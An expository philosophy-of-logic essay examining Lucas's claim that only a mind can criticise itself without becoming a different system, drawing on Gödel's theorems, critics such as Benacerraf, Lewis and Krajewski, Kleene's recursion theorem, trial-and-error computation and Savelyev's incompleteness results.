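# Can a system reflect on and correct its own performance without becoming a different system?

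## The question and the logic behind it

A system corrects itself when it detects and repairs faults in its own output or rules. The system may be a mind, a program, a formal theory or an artificial agent. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that minds and machines do this differently. He wrote that a conscious mind can reflect on itself and criticise its own performance without needing an extra part. In his view, a machine can "consider" its performance in a manner of speaking, but once it takes that performance into account it becomes "a different machine", because it now consists of the original plus a "new part".

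The claim matters for programs that edit their own code. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected that machines would soon help to write their own programmes, predict the effects of changes to their own structure and modify themselves based on results. Suppose an engineer tests such a program, or proves something about it, and the program then rewrites part of itself. The engineer's result still applies if the rewritten program is the same system; otherwise, the engineer may have to start again.

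### Three ways of taking a performance into account

Lucas's phrase covers at least three procedures, and a toy spelling program shows how much they differ. The program applies two rules to every word, one after the other. The first changes "ie" to "ei" after a c, and the second changes a doubled i to a single i.

One procedure is rereading, in which the program runs its output through the same rules again. On the first pass, the c rule doesn't apply to "reciieve", so the program only removes one i, leaving "recieve". On the second pass, the c rule applies and changes the word to "receive". The program has corrected its own output using only the rules that produced it. But it also turns "science" into "sceince", and rereading can't fix this because "sceince" breaks neither rule.

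Monitoring adds a separate component, the monitor, which examines the performance of the first. Here the monitor could be a dictionary with a routine that looks up every word the program has changed and restores the typist's version if the new one isn't in the dictionary. This monitor catches "sceince", but the two rules stay the same, so the program makes the same mistake at the next "science" and the monitor undoes it again.

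In rewriting, the program changes the rules themselves. It might add an exception for "science", or delete the c rule because typists keep undoing its corrections. Either change stops the mistake from recurring, but if the program deletes the rule, it will also stop correcting "recieve".

Writers on self-correction distinguish the object level, which is the process that does the task, from the meta level, which is the process that examines or changes that process. Applying the two rules to a typist's words happens at the object level, while looking up the results and editing the rules happen at the meta level. The same mechanism can play both roles, as the two rules do in rereading.

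### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

Lucas drew his conclusion about machines from two theorems about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms together with rules of inference, where a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A machine can therefore check any proposed proof. The sentences that have proofs are the system's theorems.

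A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency matters because in standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system proves everything. A system is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation.

The first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system T containing a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some sentence in T's language can be neither proved nor disproved in T. A small amount of arithmetic is enough, such as Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and no principle of induction. The theorem also covers systems on other subjects, such as set theory, if that much arithmetic can be translated into their language.

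The argument runs as follows.

1. Give every formula, and every finite sequence of formulas, a code number by some mechanical scheme. Since a machine can check proofs, "x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y" is now a computable relation between numbers. T contains enough arithmetic to get every particular case of it right.
2. Write Prov(A) for the arithmetical sentence stating that some number is the code of a proof of A. Whenever T proves A, it also proves Prov(A), because it can verify the proof in question.
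3. A general lemma supplies, for any property of code numbers that T can express, a sentence that T proves equivalent to the statement that its own code has that property. Take the property of having no proof in T. The result is the Gödel sentence G, for which T proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)".
4. Suppose T proved G. By step 2 it would prove Prov(G), and by step 3 it would prove not-Prov(G). T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.
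5. Then no number is the code of a proof of G, which is just what G amounts to. G is therefore true, provided that T is consistent.
6. Suppose instead that T proved not-G. It would then prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of 0, of 1, of 2 and of every other particular number that it does not. A system can do this without strict contradiction, so Gödel assumed a somewhat stronger property than consistency in order to exclude it. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which plain consistency is enough.

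People often say that G "says of itself" that it is unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against taking this too literally, since the lemma shows only that two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they mean the same thing.

G is unprovable only relative to a given system such as T. If we add G to T as a new axiom, the enlarged system proves it in one line. But the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does every further extension whose axioms a machine can recognise. Some weaker or different theories are complete, including arithmetic with addition alone, the elementary theory of the real numbers and elementary Euclidean geometry.

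The second incompleteness theorem concerns the consistency statement Con(T), an arithmetical sentence meaning that T has no proof of a chosen absurdity such as 0 = 1. If T is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, then T does not prove Con(T). This is because step 4 can be carried out within T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which step 4 rules out for a consistent system.

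This theorem is more delicate than the first because it depends on how one writes the consistency statement. Rosser's version of provability counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code. For a consistent system, this version gives the same theorems as the ordinary one, yet T can prove its own "consistency" in those terms. Logicians still debate what the theorem forbids. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, reads it as ruling out what he calls compact proofs, in which the proofs of all the separate numerical cases fit inside some finitely axiomatised fragment of Peano arithmetic (Robinson's axioms plus induction). He points out that mathematicians also use non-compact reasoning, for instance in the standard proof that Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments.

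T's consistency may still be provable from outside T. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936 using a stronger form of induction that Peano arithmetic itself cannot justify.

T can check every individual proof it produces. Through the coding, it can also state a great deal about its own proofs in its ordinary language about numbers, so it needs no added component to make meta-level statements. Alfred Tarski showed, however, that no such system can define truth for its own language. T's self-correction is also limited because a consistent T cannot prove that its rules as a whole will never lead to contradiction. Löb's theorem later sharpened this result by specifying when a system can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

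### The machine as a formal system

To get from formal systems to machines, Lucas argued that a machine has only a definite number of types of operation and a definite number of built-in initial assumptions. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the types of operation as rules of inference, any run of the machine corresponds to a proof, a sequence of formulas each following from earlier ones by a rule. The sentences the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of the corresponding formal system.

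Lucas also allowed for chance. A machine might choose its next step by counting radioactive decays, provided it chooses only among permissible steps, because the description on paper covers what the machine can do, not only what it will do. If the machine is consistent and capable of simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true. Most logicians reject Lucas's further claim that a mind can see that this sentence is true.

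This translation also largely explains why a system that corrects itself can seem to become a "different" one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes Lucas's later reply to those who would give the machine its missing sentence: doing so "makes the machine a different machine with a different Gödelian sentence". For formal systems this is true by definition, because a formal system consists only of its axioms and rules. Whether it is also true of machines depends on how much of a machine the translation captures, and the translation handles at least three things badly.

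Turing asked how a learning machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules never change. Learning alters only lesser rules that hold temporarily, an arrangement he compared to the Constitution of the United States. Suppose the spelling program contained from the beginning an instruction to erase any rule whose changes typists undo ten times. Erasing the c rule would then change its table of spelling rules but not its program in Turing's complete sense.

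Lucas also preferred the complete description, at least when answering proposals to let a machine acquire new axioms. He replied that if a definite rule generates the axioms, the Gödel argument applies to the system with that rule included. The reply is fair, but it weakens his position, because on the complete description a machine that learns by a built-in rule has taken its performance into account and remained the same machine.

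A formal system also takes no input from the world once its axioms are fixed, whereas a machine's output may depend on what people tell it. The philosopher David Lewis distinguished the arithmetical sentences Lucas would produce when nobody accuses him of being a particular machine from those he would produce when somebody does. In Lucas's restatement of the point in a rejoinder, a machine likewise has an ordinary output and an output when accused of being machine N. So a machine may have a different set of "theorems" for each input without any change in its program.

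The last omission is revisable output, since people and programs can take back what they have said, while a theorem stays a theorem. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine working as designed produces a falsehood. A machine that generalises from observations will sometimes commit errors of conclusion, and Turing did not regard this as a defect. In a 1947 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that if a machine "is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

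Lucas discusses a mathematical version suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, in which a machine adopts unproved conjectures as axioms and drops them if they lead to contradiction. Lucas answered that provisional axioms produced by rules are still open to the Gödel argument, provided, as he adds in a footnote, that some mechanical procedure can list the added formulas. His answer looks too quick, because Gödel's theorem needs a collection of sentences that is both consistent and listable. A procedure can list everything that Rogers's machine ever asserts, but that collection includes the mistakes, so it may be inconsistent. The sentences the machine asserts and never withdraws may well be consistent, but there may be no procedure for listing them, because no finite stretch of running shows that a sentence is safe from withdrawal.

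### Two questions

In his sentence about the machine with a "new part", Lucas answers both whether self-correction needs a component beyond the one that performs and whether it produces a different system. He treats the new part as the reason the machine is new, but the spelling program shows that the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other.

| | Same system afterwards | Different system afterwards |
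|---|---|---|
| No extra component | The program runs its two rules a second time and turns "recieve" into "receive". | The program erases its c rule. It has one rule fewer than before and treats "recieve" differently. |
| Extra component | A program built with a dictionary monitor uses it to restore "science". Its code does not change. | A program that had no monitor installs one, and from then on its output differs. |

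Lucas puts minds in the top left cell and machines in the bottom right. The top right entry is the most open to dispute, because it depends on counting the program as different once its spelling rules have changed. Someone who identifies the program by Turing's complete rules, including the instruction for erasing, would move that entry one cell to the left.

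## Lucas's argument that only a mind needs no extra part

Lucas makes the remark about the extra part near the end of his 1961 paper. He spends most of the paper arguing against mechanism, the view that a machine could in principle do everything a mind does, and he bases his account of self-criticism on that argument.

### The argument in steps

1. A consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
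2. A mind can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true. So the mind is not that machine.
3. The mechanist may add the missing sentence, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence, and the mind can see that this one is true as well.
4. The mechanist may instead install a "Gödelizing operator", which works out the Gödel sentence of the system so far, adds it, and repeats the process without end. Lucas answers that a machine with the operator is a different machine from one without it, and that the Gödel argument applies to it as well, since a finite rule generates the additions.
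5. The mechanist may let the machine make mistakes and correct them. Lucas holds that Gödel's results still apply to such a machine. Only a machine that is inconsistent at bottom escapes, and he denies that it could resemble a mind.
6. A machine's Gödel sentence concerns that very machine. Putting the sentence to the machine amounts to asking about its own processes, or in Lucas's phrase asking it "to be self-conscious".
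7. A conscious being can deal with such questions because it is a unity. It can consider its own performance and "not be other than that which did the performance". A machine can take its performance into account only by becoming the old machine with a new part.
8. So a mind needs no extra part in order to criticise itself, and it has no weak spot like the machine's Gödel sentence.

In *Satan stultified*, a reply to his critics that first appeared in 1968, Lucas (2003) presents his argument against the mechanist as a recipe for disproof. The mechanist must first say which machine he takes Lucas to be, and Lucas then finds a sentence that he can produce as true and the machine cannot. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the text of a talk he gave in 1990, Lucas (2003) says that this refutes the particular machine under discussion by reasoning the mechanist has to accept. He admits, however, that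 he is "hand-waving" when he gives the assurance that similar reasoning will always be available against the next machine.

### What the theorem contributes to the last step

Lucas supports the claim that a conscious being is a unity by arguing that if it knows something, it also knows that it knows, and knows that it knows that it knows, for as long as anyone cares to ask. In his view, people stop asking because the questions become pointless, and the concept of a conscious being already includes the ability to go on answering them. He treats talk of parts of the mind as only a metaphor and rejects the picture of a stack of selves, each watching the one below. He then concedes that his thesis "begins to become more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery".

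The concession goes further than he seems to realise. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent machine can prove, but it gives no comparable result about minds. It applies to a mind only if the mind corresponds to a consistent formal system, in which case the mind also has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. The claim that a mind can take itself into account without any addition therefore has to come entirely from the concept of a mind. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher of mathematics Stanisław Krajewski (2020) points out that anyone who simply assumes that a self-conscious mind does not follow a machine's rules has assumed the conclusion and no longer needs Gödel.

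Even for machines, Gödel's theorem supports less than Lucas takes from it. He says that a machine with a Gödelizing operator is a different machine from one without it, but this doesn't imply his other claim, that a single machine becomes different by considering itself. A machine that had the operator from the start can apply it a thousand times under the same program. There will still be a sentence it can't prove, but this limits its output without changing its construction.

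The word "part" causes a similar difficulty. The machine might store a new axiom as one more line in a list that its existing routines already read, without adding a component that inspects the rest.

When Lucas works out a machine's Gödel sentence, he asserts a sentence he had never asserted before. If adding a sentence makes a machine a different machine, it should also make Lucas a different mind. He avoids this conclusion by calling the mind "already complete", so that working out the sentence only exercises an ability it always had. But a machine can also have abilities before it uses them. To treat the two cases differently, Lucas has to assume that the machine's abilities do not extend to its Gödel sentence while the mind's do, which is the disputed claim that minds outdo machines.

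Lucas also protects his position through his use of the word "machine". Turing had compared minds to an atomic pile, in which little happens below a critical size and a great deal above it, and suggested that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to produce ideas of its own. Lucas allows that this could happen, but he would then say that the thing had ceased to be a machine, because nobody could understand the whole through the operations of its parts. Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk from 1996, repeats that people may one day create something of silicon with a mind of its own. An artificial system that criticised itself with no extra part would therefore not refute him, since he could classify it as a mind. This makes his claim about machines hard to test, and of little use to an engineer deciding whether a particular program needs a monitor.

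### Objections to the claim that minds outdo machines

Many of the replies to Lucas concern only the contest between mind and machine. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf (2003) explicitly sets aside Lucas's comments on self-reflective consciousness as peripheral and rebuilds the rest of the argument as a strict proof.

The proof concerns a reasoner who can prove only truths. The reasoner's output is everything that follows logically from what the reasoner can prove. This output is consistent, because truths never contradict one another, and the reasoner can prove that it is consistent by giving this same argument. Now suppose a machine W meets three conditions.

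- The reasoner can prove that W contains Robinson arithmetic.
- The reasoner can prove that all of W's theorems belong to the output.
- W proves everything in the output.

The reasoner can prove that W's theorems belong to a consistent collection, and so can prove that W is consistent. The reasoner knows W's program and its arithmetic, and so can express this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). W proves everything in the output, so W proves Con(W). W is then inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, and so is the output, since it contains W's theorems, which contradicts the output's consistency.

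So no machine meets all three conditions, and Lucas concludes that no machine can prove everything he can. Benacerraf replies that either of the other two conditions may be the one that fails. Lucas may be a machine whose program is so complex that he cannot find out which machine he is, in which case he could not prove the required facts about that machine. Benacerraf concludes that a machine cannot obey the old injunction to "know thyself".

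In his 1968 reply, Lucas calls this position empty, because a mechanist who says Lucas is a machine but will not say which one has told him only that he is himself. He also calls it incoherent, because the mechanist asserts that some program represents Lucas, although for each particular program there is an argument that it does not.

Neither charge succeeds. We can know that a lock has a combination without being able to discover it, and Krajewski describes a similar case for minds. In it, robots on the Moon evolve over many generations until one of them, Luke, has exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Everyone knows that Luke runs on some program, but the program is too intricate for anyone to read. The charge of incoherence fails because Lucas's argument works against a particular program only if he can establish that the program is consistent, and Benacerraf argues that he may be unable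 to do so.

If Benacerraf is right, we may never know our own program. But that doesn't mean we need an extra part to criticise our performance, since people notice slips in their arithmetic without knowing how their brains do arithmetic.

David Lewis's first objection, from 1969, also doesn't address the extra part. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it using "Lucas arithmetic", the arithmetic that machines can produce plus the Gödel sentences that Lucas says humans can see to be true. Lewis agreed that no machine could produce all of Lucas arithmetic, but he saw no reason to believe that Lucas could verify, in general, whether a given sentence belongs to it. Lucas answered in 1970 that he needs only the small part relevant to the machine he is accused of being.

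This answer works against one named machine whose consistency nobody disputes. It doesn't justify the general conclusion, since Lucas might some day face a machine whose Gödel sentence he could not verify. The statistician I. J. Good raised the same worry by imagining ever longer series of added Gödel sentences. In his 1996 talk, Lucas replies that he needs no rule for continuing the series, because people can improvise when the standard methods fail. Perhaps they can, but Lucas is again assuming the ability that is in dispute.

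The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected when Lucas first described the argument to him. Gödel's reasoning shows only that a system T's Gödel sentence G is true if T is consistent, and T can prove that much itself. A mind gets further than T only if it knows that T is consistent, and if T is complicated, it may not know this. Lucas himself mentioned W. V. Quine's set theory New Foundations, which nobody had proved consistent by 1968.

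Lucas answers that he can get the missing premise from the mechanist. He compares the procedure to a preliminary and a final university examination. In the preliminary, the mechanist has to vouch that the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent machine would assert anything and could not represent a mind. In the final, Lucas uses this assurance to conclude that G is true, which the machine cannot do. He can also ask the mechanist whether the machine proves G. If it does, it is inconsistent. If it doesn't, there is at least one sentence it fails to prove, so it is consistent and G is true.

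Lucas's argument relies on the mechanist to say whether a machine is consistent. Krajewski points out that no mechanical procedure can list all and only the consistent machines. A mechanist who could always answer correctly would therefore have non-mechanical powers, and Lucas would be assuming in his opponent what he set out to prove about minds. A mechanist without such powers might vouch in good faith for an inconsistent machine, which would lead Lucas to assert a falsehood. Krajewski adds that a machine could carry out the whole interrogation, since asking the question and drawing the conclusion both follow a fixed routine.

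### Objections that reach the extra part

In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley objects that a "logical conjuring-trick" is the wrong way to settle the issue, though he has no wish to defend mechanism. His best-known contribution to the debate, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If the sentence is true, Lucas cannot assert it without becoming inconsistent, although other people can.

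In the 1996 talk, Lucas gives a general reply to critics who point to limits on minds. He says he claimed only that a mind differs from each particular machine in at least one respect, not that minds are superior to machines in every respect. This reply protects his case against mechanism, but it doesn't support his further claim that the mind has no weakness of its own when it considers itself.

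Lucas could also dismiss Whiteley's sentence as defective. In the 1990 paper, he says that one can dismiss "This statement is untrue" as viciously self-referential, whereas Gödel's coding turns the machine's sentence into proper arithmetic. Whiteley's sentence is in ordinary English, without such coding, so perhaps it expresses nothing definite. But Lucas's claim about unity isn't restricted to arithmetic. He says that a conscious being can deal with questions about itself that a machine can't, and it would be odd to exclude Whiteley's question because it is in English.

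Benacerraf gives a more exact version in an appendix. Let K be the sentence "I cannot prove K", and suppose I accept the principle that whatever I can prove is true.

1. If I can prove K, then K is true, so I cannot prove K.
2. Therefore I cannot prove K.
3. But this is what K states, and I have just proved it. So I can prove K.

This reasoning does not involve a machine. The trouble comes from combining the principle about my own proofs with the assumption that the derivation counts as one of them. Benacerraf admits that the result casts doubt on his own reconstruction of Lucas, which relies on similar principles.

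Lucas can escape by giving up the idea that everything he produces as true is true. He does describe himself as prone to error, and in 1990 he says that a person can know something even though he might conceivably be wrong. That is a sensible view of our confidence in our own consistency, but it doesn't separate minds from machines, because no theorem of Gödel's prevents a machine from assigning a high probability to its own consistency.

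Benacerraf also asks why a machine, which he calls Maud, couldn't give the sort of informal argument that Lucas gives. Neither Maud nor Lucas can derive Maud's Gödel sentence from Maud's axioms. Maud can prove that the sentence is true if Maud is consistent, and it might keep a second class of conclusions that it accepts without counting them as proofs. In 1968, Lucas replied that Maud's program governs both classes, so everything Maud produces still corresponds to some formal system. He is right that calling a conclusion informal doesn't exempt it from Gödel's theorem. But his reply also describes one machine whose single program both proves theorems and evaluates them, without needing a new part to move from one activity to the other.

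Lewis's later paper, *Lucas against Mechanism II* (1979), makes this more precise by distinguishing Lucas's ordinary output from his output when accused of being a machine. Lewis grants that the ordinary arithmetical output is true and includes the axioms of Peano arithmetic. He also grants that Lucas, when accused of being machine M, adds a Gödel sentence stating that M's output is consistent. If Lucas is in fact M, the argument depends on which of M's outputs that sentence describes.

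If the sentence describes M's ordinary output, it is true. M can produce it when accused without contradiction, because the sentence is not part of the output it describes.

If the sentence asserting consistency describes the output M produces under accusation, it is also part of that output. By Gödel's second theorem, M can then produce the sentence only if that output is inconsistent, which would make the sentence false. Lucas might insist that the sentence is true, but to show this he would have to assume the truth of an output that includes it. He has not refuted the accusation in either case.

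A simple machine shows what the first case means for the extra part. Without input, the machine lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If someone gives it the program of any machine, it continues the list and adds a sentence stating that the given machine's ordinary output is consistent. If someone gives it its own program, it adds the consistency statement for Peano arithmetic, which is true but not among its ordinary theorems. The machine has then taken its ordinary performance into account without changing its program.

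This machine hasn't checked anything, since it would vouch just as readily for an inconsistent machine. On Lewis's account, Lucas's policy is the same, because he answers every accusation with the appropriate sentence. Lucas's rule that the mechanist must vouch for consistency would exclude some bad candidates, but the simple machine could be given the same rule. Nor does the rule make Lucas's refutation succeed, because a careful mechanist would vouch for M's ordinary output and decline to vouch for an output that includes whatever Lucas is about to add.

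Lucas could insist that a true self-critic must consider its whole performance, including the criticism it is now making. Lewis's machine doesn't do this, but Lewis's second case shows that Lucas has no argument that he does it either.

Putnam also suggested that human beings are inconsistent machines. Such a machine would prove its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's usual argument would not work against it. Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. Our contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, rather than a policy. When we notice a contradiction, we give up one of the two conflicting claims. We also refuse to assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent machine would not.

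He then considers a machine whose inconsistency is hidden. Whenever it proves both a sentence and its negation, it rejects the longer proof. In effect, a monitor suppresses the contradiction and leaves the faulty axioms in place. Lucas calls this special pleading, because the machine applies a rule of inference in one case but not in another only because the result is unwelcome. A reasonable mind gives up the faulty axiom and looks for a better one.

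Lucas's criticism of the hidden contradiction is persuasive, but it commits him to the view that a mind properly corrects itself by changing its rules, and that view undermines his claim about machines. In 1968, he writes that the output of a rational agent is "at least, a series of formal systems", produced by a commitment to avoid contradiction that nobody can fully formalise. In his example, logicians found that naive set theory was inconsistent and replaced it with Ernst Zermelo's axioms. Lucas doesn't suggest that this change made them different minds.

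Lucas says that changing a machine's axioms makes it a different machine, yet he identifies a mind by what persists while its axioms change. A mechanist can instead identify the machine by Turing's complete rules. In 1990, Lucas discusses such a machine, which constantly checks for contradictions and revises its axioms when it finds one. He objects that it would need exact instructions about how to check and which axioms to revise first. Even if the objection shows that this machine has a Gödel sentence, it doesn't show that each revision adds a part or produces a new machine, because the instructions stay the same throughout. This seems the most serious difficulty for Lucas's argument about the extra part, because it arises from his own defence of the mind.

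We might still be inconsistent in some way too obscure to have shown up. In 1990 Lucas concedes that his Gödelian argument has no force against this possibility. He argues instead that mechanists claim to be rational, and that if every mind is ultimately inconsistent, nobody can make a rational case for anything, including mechanism. Krajewski, though a critic, largely agrees that accepting unavoidable inconsistency would make rational debate impossible. But he also observes that large programs with hidden bugs work well in regular use, and that the paradoxes of set theory did not disrupt ordinary mathematics when they appeared. Those examples suggest that a hidden contradiction in one place need not ruin a good argument in another. Paraconsistent logics are designed so that a single contradiction does not imply every sentence.

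### Where specialists stand now

Krajewski reported in 2020 that the dominant view among mathematical logicians is that Lucas's argument against mechanism is wrong. His survey doesn't cover opinion on the unity of the mind, and there is no comparable verdict on Lucas's claim that only a mind needs no extra part.

In 1990, Lucas took some comfort in his critics' disagreement about where he had gone wrong. Krajewski admits that this disagreement is awkward. Some critics say that we may be consistent machines without knowing it, and others that we may be inconsistent machines. These can't both be true, but they cover the alternatives, so Lucas's argument fails either way.

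Krajewski also gives a proof that does not depend on whether we are consistent. He numbers all machines by some mechanical scheme and supposes that Lucas, or anyone else, has a mechanical method that takes the number n of any consistent machine and produces an arithmetical sentence F(n) that the machine does not prove. F(n) need not be a Gödel sentence, or even true.

The collection of all these answers is inconsistent. To see why, suppose it is consistent. Because the method is mechanical, some machine, say number k, lists exactly these answers. Machine k is then consistent, so the method's answer to it, F(k), must be a sentence that machine k does not list. But F(k) is one of the answers, so machine k does list it. This is a contradiction, so anyone who accepts every answer the method gives has accepted an inconsistent set of sentences.

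Lucas would deny that his method is mechanical. In the 1990 paper he says that once a person has "got the hang" of the Gödelian argument, they can adapt it to cases that no earlier specification covered. Krajewski replies that this assumes the non-mechanical ability that the argument was meant to establish. The reply seems right, but it only defeats the proof and leaves open whether people have the ability.

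Gödel similarly believed that the mind surpasses any machine but did not think his theorems alone proved it. In a summary he gave the logician Hao Wang in 1972, he said that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition may exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, though they could not prove the equivalence. Krajewski accepts that minds may turn out not to be machines. On his account, Gödel's theorem rules out only the possibility that a mind is equivalent to a consistent machine and can also prove the sentence that expresses that machine's consistency.

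## Programs that contain their own description

Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent machine can prove, but it doesn't stop a machine from examining itself. A fixed program can work with a complete copy of its own text, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a machine needs a new part to examine itself.

Programmers can make a program describe itself by including instructions for rebuilding its text. They can't include the full text because the program would have to be longer than the copy inside it, and that copy would have to contain a further copy, without end.

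### The recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that this is always possible. Let f be any computable procedure that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some further data. Kleene's recursion theorem states that there is a program e such that, for every input x,

e(x) = f(e, x).

So e does with its own text whatever f does with the text of a program. For example, f might count the letters, search for a known type of bug, or run the program for a thousand steps on a test case.

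The proof uses a routine s that fixes one input of a program in advance. If p is a program with two inputs, then s(p, a) is the text of a program that takes a single input y and runs p on a and y. To produce this text, s only has to copy p and add a line at the top that sets p's first input to a.

1. Let q be the program that takes inputs z and y, works out the text s(z, z), and runs f on that text and y.
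2. Let e be s(q, q), which is q with its own text fixed as its first input.
3. By the definition of s, running e on y means running q on the inputs q and y.
4. By the definition of q, this means running f on s(q, q) and y.
5. But s(q, q) is e, so e(y) = f(e, y).

If f simply returns the text it receives, e is a program that prints itself. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
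print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. In the template, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` is a line break, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. Filling the gap completes the program's first line, and the rest of the template supplies the second. The program contains the template only once but uses it both as the pattern and as the text that fills the gap, so the template doesn't need to contain a copy of itself.

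A program can also run and test its own text. Suppose the spelling program from earlier is installed with a routine that rebuilds its spelling code, runs that code on a list of correctly spelled words, and adds an exception to its table for every word the code changes. The code turns "science" into "sceince", so the program adds an exception for "science". It has found and repaired a fault in its own spelling rules without changing its code.

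The testing routine is a monitor, but the program had it from the start and didn't need to acquire a new part.

### Why a description is not a prediction

A program that has its own text may still be unable to work out what it will do. Suppose a predictor P, given the text of any program, always stops and prints either 1, meaning that the program will print 1, or 0, meaning that it won't. By the recursion theorem, we can write a contrary program C that does the following.

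1. It rebuilds its own text.
2. It runs P on this text.
3. It prints 0 if P's prediction is 1, and prints 1 if P's prediction is 0.

P is wrong about C. The argument works against every predictor, so no program that always gives an answer can correctly predict the output of every program. We can also make C run forever when P predicts that it will stop, and stop when P predicts that it will run forever. This gives Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

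The argument rules out a general predictor, but many particular programs can predict themselves. A program that always prints 7 could begin by correctly predicting that it will print 7. We can also predict C from outside by running it. But C can't obtain a correct prediction from P and then do something different.

A program also can't find out its own answer by running a full copy of itself first, because the copy would start another copy and none of them would ever answer. The spelling program avoids this because its testing routine runs only the spelling rules, but this means the routine doesn't test itself.

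People are in much the same position as C. Someone who hears a prediction that she will raise her left hand can raise her right hand instead. So Lucas cannot use this limit on self-prediction to distinguish minds from machines.

A running program also has trouble observing its present state. In *Gödel Machines*, which describes a design for programs that rewrite themselves, Schmidhuber (2003) gives the example of the instruction pointer, the number that marks which instruction a computer will run next. Any program that reads the pointer changes it many times while reading it. The hardware can store a snapshot at regular intervals, and the program can sometimes deduce the pointer's value by analysing its own code. Schmidhuber accepts that the program may still be unable to learn some values, and compares this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

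### Answers the machine can take back

No program can answer the halting question correctly for every program and input if its first answer has to stand. But a fixed program can if we allow it to change its answer.

1. It prints "does not halt".
2. It runs the program on the input, one step at a time.
3. If the program stops, it prints "halts" and finishes.

The program changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold described this kind of trial-and-error computation in 1965.

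The drawback is that nobody can tell in general whether "does not halt" is the final answer. If a program could always recognise a final answer, we could decide the halting question after all by waiting until it did so.

*Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (Savelyev, 2020) describes a similar machine for equations in whole numbers. The machine works through growing lists of equations and candidate solutions. In each round, it marks an equation as having no solution unless one of the candidates so far solves it.

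The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so for a very long time such a machine would wrongly answer that the equation has no solution. The equation x² = 2y² has no solution in positive whole numbers, so the same answer is right from the first round. Until the machine reaches the solution of the first equation, it gives the same answer for both.

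These machines correct their output by continuing the same search and replacing an answer when the search finds something new. They do this without changing their program or adding a separate monitor.

### Incompleteness for machines that correct their errors

Lucas claimed that Gödel's results cover self-correcting machines. Rogers's machine exposed a gap in this claim, because there may be no way to list the sentences that such a machine never withdraws. Savelyev's work fills this gap.

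He considers a machine that prints sentences of arithmetic, each with a plus sign to put the sentence forward or a minus sign to withdraw it. A sentence is stable if the machine puts it forward at some point and never withdraws it afterwards.

Suppose that all the stable sentences of such a machine M are true. Savelyev then finds a true sentence that they don't prove.

1. Consider programs that receive the text of a program and print a running verdict of "yes" or "no". Call such a program self-approving if, when it receives its own text, it eventually prints "yes" and never goes back to "no".
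2. Build a program D that watches M. When D receives the text of a program T, it looks for a proof that T is not self-approving, using only sentences that M currently puts forward. D prints "yes" while it has such a proof. If M withdraws one of the premises, D prints "no" and looks for another proof, preferring premises that have stood longest.
3. Give D its own text. If M's stable sentences prove that D is not self-approving, D will eventually find a lasting proof and settle on "yes". D is then self-approving, so true sentences have proved something false, which is impossible.
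4. So M's stable sentences don't prove that D is not self-approving. D therefore never settles on "yes", and it is true that D is not self-approving.

Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, replaces the assumption of truth with a weaker one, 1-consistency. A theory containing basic arithmetic is 1-consistent if it is consistent and never proves that some number has a mechanically checkable property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks that property. If M's stable sentences are 1-consistent and prove the axioms of Peano arithmetic, then there is a true sentence they don't prove, and they can't prove their own 1-consistency.

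Ordinary consistency would not be enough. Savelyev notes that Peano arithmetic has consistent and complete extensions that trial-and-error methods can reach. A machine can arrive at one by going through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, adopting each provisionally while it searches for contradictions. When it finds a contradiction, it replaces the latest sentence responsible with its negation and reconsiders the sentences after it. Each sentence changes status only finitely many times, so the machine eventually settles on either the sentence or its negation.

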